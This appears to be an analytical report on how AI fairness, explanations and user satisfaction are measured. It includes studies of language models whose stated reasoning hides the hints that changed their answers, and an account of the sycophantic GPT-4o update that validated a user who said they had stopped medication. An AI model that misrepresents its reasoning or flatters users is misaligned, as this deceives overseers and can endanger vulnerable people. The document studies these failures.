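Participants disagreed most about the affirmative algorithm. More liberal participants trusted and supported it more in hiring, and in the bail experiment non-white participants rated it as fairer than white participants did. These splits were much smaller than the overall effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.02 or 0.03, but they wouldn't show up in an average rating. If half of a company's users rate a system 6 out of 7 and the other half rate it 2, the average is 4, the same as if nobody had a strong opinion.

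People also seem to care about why groups differ. In statistics, infra-marginality is the problem that measures such as error rates can differ between groups simply because the groups have different underlying distributions. For *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems on a scale from 1 to 7:

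- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both races. With no information about the separate models, they gave the highest rating to equal accuracy at the higher level. But when the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. This preference is odd because 88% accuracy for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a baseline and judged the final system against it.

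The preference for keeping the gap was clearer when the race with less training data had the higher accuracy, since a shortage of data could not explain the gap. When the race with more data had the higher accuracy, the differences between the ratings were not significant. A monitor that computes only the size of the gap would give the same reading in both cases.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers kept only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey, mostly young people with some technical background. The researchers report significance tests but no effect sizes, and the tests treat ratings as independent although each person answered 28 questions. The preference for the unequal system was also weaker when the alternative had 88% for both than when it had 83% for both.

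*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that companies can detect perceived unfairness from people's behaviour without asking them. In three experiments with 368, 713 and 416 people, participants played small business owners who applied to a bank for loans. Applying cost 50 coins and approval paid 100. Participants could apply up to ten times, pay to try to improve their credit score, or quit after the first application. One version of the bank's model approved one group 20 percentage points less often than the other at every credit level.

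People in the disadvantaged group rated the biased model as less fair, but they kept applying and trying to improve their scores. A bank that tracked only applications would have missed both the bias and the discontent. Participants had a financial reason to keep applying, since it was profitable on average whenever the chance of approval was above 50%. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where people could not improve their credit scores, bias did affect their willingness to stay. Behaviour may therefore reveal perceived unfairness in some settings, but a bank could not rely on it.

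### Bias that a single decision does not reveal

Participants in the loan experiments could see the bias because, after each round, the researchers showed them a summary of decisions on both groups, which real applicants seldom get.

Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. If five qualified women compare their results, there is a 33% chance that the system rejected none of them. If five qualified men do the same, there is a 41% chance that it rejected at least one. Neither group could learn much from comparing results. An employer with 1,000 qualified applicants of each sex would expect 200 rejected women and 100 rejected men, a gap of more than six standard errors. To find the gap, the employer has to record each applicant's sex and know who was qualified, but no applicant has to suspect anything.

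People can miss a bias even when they see more than their own case. Penn State's announcement *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which 769 people looked at photographs used to train a system that recognises emotions. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. Most participants saw no sign that the system would treat races unequally. They tended to notice a problem only when they saw the system misread Black people's expressions. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), the paper behind the announcement, reports that Black participants perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black.

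People harmed by a bias may be better at noticing it, but they are often a minority of users. If they make up a tenth of survey respondents, the average will mostly reflect the opinions of people who are less likely to have seen the problem.

*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of respondents recognised that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm that they had encountered bias themselves, and 37% were unsure. Many people seem to know that they cannot tell whether they have encountered bias, and being unsure is sensible for someone who has seen only their own conversations.

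Showing people the statistics helps them see which groups fare worst. Verheyden and colleagues built FairAware, a dashboard that displays four fairness metrics for a system that recommends job vacancies. They created data on 10,000 fictional candidates, with biases built in, and asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to name the group that fared worst on a characteristic of their choice, such as age or gender. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong.

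Participants who spent longer on the task did better, but those who understood the metrics better did not. The dashboard showed which groups had the worst scores, so participants could find the answer without knowing what the scores meant. After using it, the median participant scored only 43% on a test of how the metrics and the overall score worked. Participants' own ratings of how well they understood the tool correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test results (0.26). The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

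This is a problem for organisations that want the public to help choose a fairness formula, because people need to know what each metric measures to weigh one against another. A program can find the worst-off group faster than any of these participants, so human judgement is most needed in choosing the formula. The participants spent only about 17 minutes on the tasks, and their test scores rose slightly, so they might do better with more practice. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension checks before anyone relies on people's preferences.

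### Whether mistaken perceptions are worth measuring

Organisations should still ask people whether a system seems fair, even though people can overlook a real bias and resent an unbiased system that turned them down. One reason is that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Someone who believes a welfare office is biased may not apply for benefits, and an audit that finds no bias will not help if that person never hears of it or does not trust it.

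Organisations are also bad at guessing what people think. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose between having a human official decide a benefits claim and having AI decide it faster, but with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other participants to accept AI. The other participants overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A model trained on the general public's opinions would probably overestimate recipients' trust too.

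But perceived fairness is a poor substitute for a test of bias. Suppose an unbiased version of the Mechanical Turk algorithm passes 50% of workers and a biased version passes 90%. Based on figures from Wang, Harper and Zhu, the bias would lower the average rating by 0.40 points, and the extra passes would raise it by 0.4 × 1.03 = 0.41. Workers would rate the two versions as about equally fair, even when shown the error rates. Comparing ratings only among people who received the same decision would remove most of this distortion.

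A harder objection is that an organisation can make a system seem fairer by presenting it differently. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024) found that cues of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, went with higher expectations of fairness and greater trust. A company could display such cues without checking whether its system treats people equally. In an experiment with over 160 people, *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) found that some styles of explanation also increased confidence in an algorithm's fairness, while different styles were better at exposing different fairness problems. The next section covers an experiment on parole decisions that looked at such explanations more closely.

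Even the promise of an appeal might only make a system look fairer. The job seekers in 2026 preferred systems with an appeal process although nobody told them whether appeals ever succeeded, so a sham process might have attracted them just as much.

Presentation has only a limited effect, however. In the benefit surveys, mentioning a possible appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly. Lima and colleagues told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups, but this did not significantly change how they rated any of the algorithms. Amsterdam's officials met the Participation Council three times but did not win its support.

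The objection is strongest against a single overall rating, because a company can raise that without changing anything else. Answers to more specific questions are easier to compare with the facts. A company that offers appeals can ask people who appealed whether anyone considered their arguments, and count how many appeals succeeded and how long a reviewer spent on each. If people feel heard but reviewers spend ten seconds on a case and never change a decision, the high ratings are a reason to investigate the appeals process.

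## Explanations that satisfy people and explanations that are accurate

Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and tells the applicant that her income was too low. The explanation is accurate if a higher income would have led to approval with everything else unchanged. It is useful if it helps her predict or decide something, such as whether a small pay rise would be enough. It is satisfying if she finds it clear and reasonable. If the software rejected her because of her postcode, the explanation may still satisfy her, but a pay rise won't get her the loan.

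People use "explanation quality" to mean accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, but each needs its own evidence. Researchers have to change the input and run the software again to check accuracy, watch what people do with the explanation to check usefulness, and ask people whether it satisfies them. Researchers usually call an accurate explanation "faithful" and a convincing one "plausible". Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of what it does, but nobody could use them to predict its answers.

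Doshi-Velez and Kim set out three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of asking doctors to make diagnoses with a system's help and comparing their performance with a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, such as predicting the system's output or choosing the better of two explanations. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human subjects and scores explanations against a formal definition. The levels describe how close a test is to real use, so tests at the same level can measure different properties. Of the two human-grounded tasks, predicting the output measures usefulness, while choosing between explanations mostly measures satisfaction.

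### Changing the input to test an explanation

A program can test an explanation's accuracy by changing the input and checking whether the new explanation mentions any change that altered the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a version by Atanasova and colleagues that inserts random adjectives before nouns. The explanation fails if an inserted word changes the model's answer but the new explanation leaves the word out. If the answer stays the same, the test provides no information about the explanation. Passing is only weak evidence of accuracy, since an explanation can repeat a word without indicating that it affected the answer.

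A cruder check randomises the model's weights instead of altering the input. If an explanation method still produces the same output, it cannot be explaining anything about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites research by Adebayo and colleagues on methods that fail this check.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is accurate, researchers often plant a misleading hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 openly available models, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint when it changed a model's answer. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, acknowledgement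 was least common, at 35.5%, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. These figures are uncertain partly because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

The final answer reveals less than the reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who saw only the answers would therefore have found the hint mentioned about a third of the time. These figures are rough because a keyword search misses paraphrases, and words such as "source" or "pattern" can appear in a long text for other reasons.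 The models may also have chosen some of these wrong answers without the hint's influence.

Randomness is another difficulty, because a model may change its answer by chance rather than because the input changed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests overlook this. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, avoided the problem by switching off random sampling and confirming that the models repeated their choices when given the same input.

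Rastogi asked small open models to choose between short profiles and to name a fact missing from one they had rejected, then added that fact and asked again. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film, saying that its profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence with the year of death, but not when the added sentence was irrelevant. The missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than an irrelevant sentence in only one of three versions of the experiment. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

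### Why readers cannot see most of these failures

Anyone who checks the profile can catch that kind of false complaint. But an explanation can be coherent and consistent with the input and still misrepresent how the model decides.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The first explanation contains no visible mistake, so a reader needs the second answer to see that gender affected the choice. A log of the first conversation doesn't include that second answer, but the company can get it by running the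 model again with a changed input.

Longer reasoning doesn't make the failures easier to see. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted sentences from models' reasoning one at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They showed 80 university graduates four of the earlier sentences and asked which deletion had changed the later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

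In one example, a model calculating how far a runner sprints in a week wrote that each sprint was 60 metres. It had already restated the problem, including the distance, but deleting that restatement did not change what came next, while deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The test is narrow, since it used easy maths problems and a sentence can change without affecting the final answer. Still, readers who cannot tell which sentences mattered will have trouble judging whether the reasoning is accurate.

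### Explanations that help people predict a model

An imperfect explanation can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, both with and without the original explanation. The researchers scored the explanations with this formula:

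gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 33%, the share of errors removed (0.1 / 0.3). The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

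Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions better when they could read its explanations. Participants saw the explanations in a second phase, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

### Explanations that make people agree with the system

People who make decisions with an AI's help need to accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies had found explanations improved decisions only where the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their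 results.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a beer review was positive. In experiments with 1,626 people, explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Participants who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it.

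In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report much the same pattern from a November 2026 experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the model, and selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
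| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Made the correct decision overall | about 62% | about 65% |

The overall improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, but most of it could have come from people agreeing with the advice more often. A company that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked. Suppose explanations make people 4 points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. If the advice is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points. If it is right half the time, accuracy stays the same, and if it is right less often, accuracy falls. Mishra and colleagues found no significant sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants would have been more accurate, at 75%, if they had followed every recommendation.

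Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. They followed correct advice more often than those who didn't, but rejected wrong advice less often (36% of the time, compared with 42%). The effect appeared when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had made sure that agreement did not indicate accuracy.

Other research since 2020 has mostly had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. However, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce blind acceptance if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, a link to the relevant clause of a contract might make advice easier to check than a fluent paragraph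 about the contract would. *First Impressions* (2026) also cites an experiment on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate.

### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

Explanations can also warn people about a system. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 US residents without special expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates based on real court data. The researchers matched the criminal histories of Black and white candidates, and of men and women. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias.

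| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and fairness explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap in parole denials between Black and white candidates | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | Not applicable | 58.9% | 56.6% |
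| Usability rating out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations made decisions significantly fairer than unaided ones, and marginally fairer than those made with unexplained advice. The explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice uncritically, which the researchers measured by agreement with the AI. They did significantly lower usability ratings, so a company that chose its interface by those ratings would have dropped the explanations.

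The fairness result is weaker than it looks because participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition. The researchers calculated the gap for each participant and ignored its direction, so chance differences between participants could not cancel out. With eight decisions, a participant judged only four candidates of each race, and one extra mistake could change the gap by 25 points. An unbiased participant who was right 60% of the time would average an accuracy gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Those figures are close to the gaps in the experiment. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could account for most or all of the improvement. Making twice as many decisions may also have lowered the usability ratings.

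The charts could not have been accurate explanations, even if they did make people fairer, because there was no AI model behind the advice. The researchers generated the figures in the charts with random numbers to control how much bias participants saw.

### Refusals, false answers and satisfaction

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 US adults 18 AI responses to general questions on topics such as health and law. Some responses were correct and some were hallucinations (plausible but false answers). Most participants also saw either two or four refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

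Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then hallucinations, then refusals. The published averages imply satisfaction scores of about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for hallucinations, while refusals without an explanation scored 1.2. Participants also rated how accurate the answers seemed, with implied averages of about 3.9 for correct answers and 3.1 for hallucinations. They noticed a difference, but many seem to have half believed the false answers, so the study doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false.

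Some refusals gave a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. When participants saw two refusals, the reason raised their satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When they saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant. Even 1.91 is well below the satisfaction score for hallucinations. The researchers had assigned the reasons themselves, so the increase did not depend on whether the reasons were true.

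Participants did not give the system credit for caution, rating its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Their overall opinion of the system did not differ significantly between conditions either, so a survey at the end of a session could miss the dissatisfaction with individual refusals. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such preferences may teach it to guess when it should refuse. A later section covers the related risk of ratings that favour harmful replies. However, participants had nothing at stake, and someone who had acted on a false answer about their health might value a refusal more.

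### How far human judgement is needed

People's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said no. Across their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, explanations that people rated as more factual and logical did not help readers predict the model's other answers any better. Newer models may do better, but readers still see only one answer, while accuracy depends on how the model would respond to other inputs. A program can collect those responses, and people can suggest what to change in the inputs, since a tester might not think to swap the men and women in the car dilemma.

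Measuring an explanation's usefulness requires observing people, although models can sometimes stand in for them. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about what an explanation implied almost as well as the readers agreed with one another. But the benefit of an explanation depends on what the reader can already predict. In Hong and Roth's tests, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 31 points and a stronger model's by about 15. Neither figure measures how much a loan officer would gain. To find out, the bank would have to watch its officers make decisions with and without explanations, and count separately how often they accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

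Applicants' satisfaction with an explanation depends on their own judgement, so a bank that uses an AI system to assess applications has to ask them about it. Their answers matter because people may ignore an explanation they find confusing. If applicants like being told that their income was too low, the bank learns that the explanation is clear and acceptable to them. To find out whether it is true, the bank has to run the rejected applications through the system again with a higher income.

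## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Nahar and colleagues warned that a model trained on people's preferences might learn to guess when it should refuse. OpenAI had already run into a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. People who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days of the full release because it flattered users and agreed with them too easily.

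OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick remedy, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds further details.

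Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a more alarming case. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." That user may have been testing the model, but someone who was actually ill could have typed the same words.

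### What each check showed

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before the full release.

| Check | What it looks for | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill in maths, coding and chat, as well as personality and general usefulness | Generally good, especially on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
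| Expert testing | Whether the model seems helpful and respectful in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the launch process. The safety evaluations mostly concerned users who want to do harm, but a sycophantic model can harm users with no bad intentions. OpenAI also had evaluations for deception and hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

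The expert testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, the company's written standard for how its models should behave. OpenAI informally calls their sessions "vibe checks". It says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. They write that a version known internally as HH won the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return every day. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. If it is right, the testers had named the problem before the launch, and the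 company could have tested for it.

OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and now calls that the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a note on OpenAI's account, considers this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

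### Thumbs ratings as a training reward

OpenAI trains its updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, so the trained model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

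The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each reply's total is a weighted average of its two scores.

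| Weight on thumbs ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours the frank reply when 20% of the weight is taken from the primary signal, but it favours the flattering one at 40%. If two changes each took 20 points, a team that tested them one at a time would see no problem, even though together they would make training favour the flattering reply. OpenAI reports that its changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial on their own.

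OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and published no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. User ratings may not have been entirely new to training, though. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a regular part of how the company shapes its models and blames the update on too much attention to short-term feedback.

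Research on human preferences gives the explanation some support. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer human raters would prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) found a weaker effect in three datasets of human choices between answers.

| Who chose the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
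|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers acting as the user (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to a site that compares models (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user was right, and agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data could still learn to agree with users in general. None of these collections contains the ratings OpenAI used, so they show only that the mechanism is plausible.

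Thumbs ratings also counted in the A/B test. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better, so the test was not an independent check on the training. Human feedback probably helped cause the problem and then falsely reassured OpenAI, but expert testers and later the public also gave feedback that warned of it.

### Why testers and users disagreed

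A single reply often isn't enough to show that a model is sycophantic. Suppose the old model praises 90% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, and the new model praises 90% of both. Someone who asks about one good idea is equally likely to get praise from either model, while someone who asks about a bad one is more likely to get it from the new model and may well respond with a thumbs-up. To discover that the new model's praise no longer distinguishes good ideas from bad ones, a person has to try both kinds and compare the replies. Expert testers spend long enough with each model to do this, and they remember how the previous version behaved.

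The testers also judged the model against the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, while users showed what they liked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar contrast when users made false or unfounded moral claims, including claims about their relationships. People on Chatbot Arena, who choose whichever answer they like better, favoured the more agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators in Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The two groups also saw different conversations, so the question they were asked may not explain the whole difference.

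These explanations are incomplete because the A/B test measured usage patterns as well as single replies. People with the new version came back more often. But people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they enjoy the flattery, and no one can tell which from a count of visits.

It is also unclear whether most users ever disliked the update. The complaints came within a weekend, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's most vocal users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand complained, that would be half a million people. The A/B test may have correctly shown that the average user liked the update. OpenAI's stronger reasons for withdrawing it were that it broke the company's own standard and could endanger some users.

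Those users might have been the last to complain. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails would have counted as praise on a rating scale. Altman recognised that something was odd and asked colleagues to look into it, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

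A small A/B test would be unlikely to reveal such cases. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean that ChatGPT caused them. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and their ratings would barely change the average.

### How users detected sycophancy

Ordinary users can detect sycophancy when they look for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum. Some users recognised stock phrases of praise. Others ran small experiments, such as proposing deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, changing the slant of a question, or giving the same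 prompt to Claude or Gemini.

Some users who noticed the problem wrote instructions asking ChatGPT to challenge them, and some moved to another chatbot. Others learned to skip over the compliments. A company would find it hard to detect that habit from its ratings, because someone who ignores the flattery and gets a useful answer has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

Users were less reliable on the history and causes of the problem. One wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update. Another blamed a line in an old system prompt that told GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe". That line may have contributed, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts affect a model's output less than training does.

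Opinion was also divided. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 10% positive ones. These estimates are rough because they come from word lists and a self-selected group. Some people who valued ChatGPT's affirmation were dealing with trauma or isolation, and a few credited it with saving their lives. How much warmth people want depends on their judgement, and one setting will not suit everyone. But a user who wants a kind answer about a business plan may still need to know that the plan will lose money.

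### How much weight to give a tester's unease

People examined this update because it went wrong, so it is limited evidence for the obvious lesson that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. The value of testers' warnings depends heavily on how often testers also feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, which OpenAI does not say.

Suppose 10 out of 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers are uneasy about eight of those 10. If they are also uneasy about 27 of the 90 harmless updates, only 8 of their 35 warnings, or 23%, are correct. A company that blocked every update its testers were uneasy about would block more than three harmless updates for each faulty one. If the testers are uneasy about only five harmless updates, 8 of their 13 warnings, or 62%, are correct, and giving them a veto looks much more reasonable. OpenAI had released five major updates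 to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to estimate these rates with any confidence.

A vague warning is also hard for engineers to act on. "Slightly off" could refer to tone, length, accuracy or an unfamiliar style, and people who know a product well may dislike any change to it.

A company could respond to such a warning by delaying the launch for a few days and asking the testers for examples, rather than ignoring them or cancelling the update. If the testers suspected flattery, someone could write a hundred weak plans and mistaken claims, give them to the old and new models, and count how often each model agreed. This would have been much less disruptive than a public withdrawal. This type of test was also already known, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. A false alarm would take a few days' work, so following up would be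 worthwhile even if most warnings turned out to be wrong.

### Measuring sycophancy automatically

Most of what the checks missed in April 2025 was in the data, but no metric measured it. The transcripts contained the flattering replies, and OpenAI could have built a program to score them. The data didn't show what users did afterwards, such as whether anyone actually stopped taking medication.

To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paid users.

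These are large improvements, and the measurements on live traffic make it less likely that the model had only learned to handle the test messages. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, so some of the improvement could come from habits that raise the score without making the model less sycophantic. The system card reports how often people agreed with its automatic grader for factual errors, but gives no such figure for sycophancy.

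Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader against people. The grader first establishes whether the user's claim is valid, then classifies the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples, and experts' judgements on 92.9% of another 99. The people who labelled the first set discussed their disagreements before settling on labels, so the grader would probably agree less often with opinions formed without discussion.

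Researchers can use such a grader to answer questions that would take people far too long. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They also trained a small model with an automatic judge, and the model became slightly more sycophantic when the judge's criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down. Replacing human ratings with an automatic reward therefore does not remove the risk.

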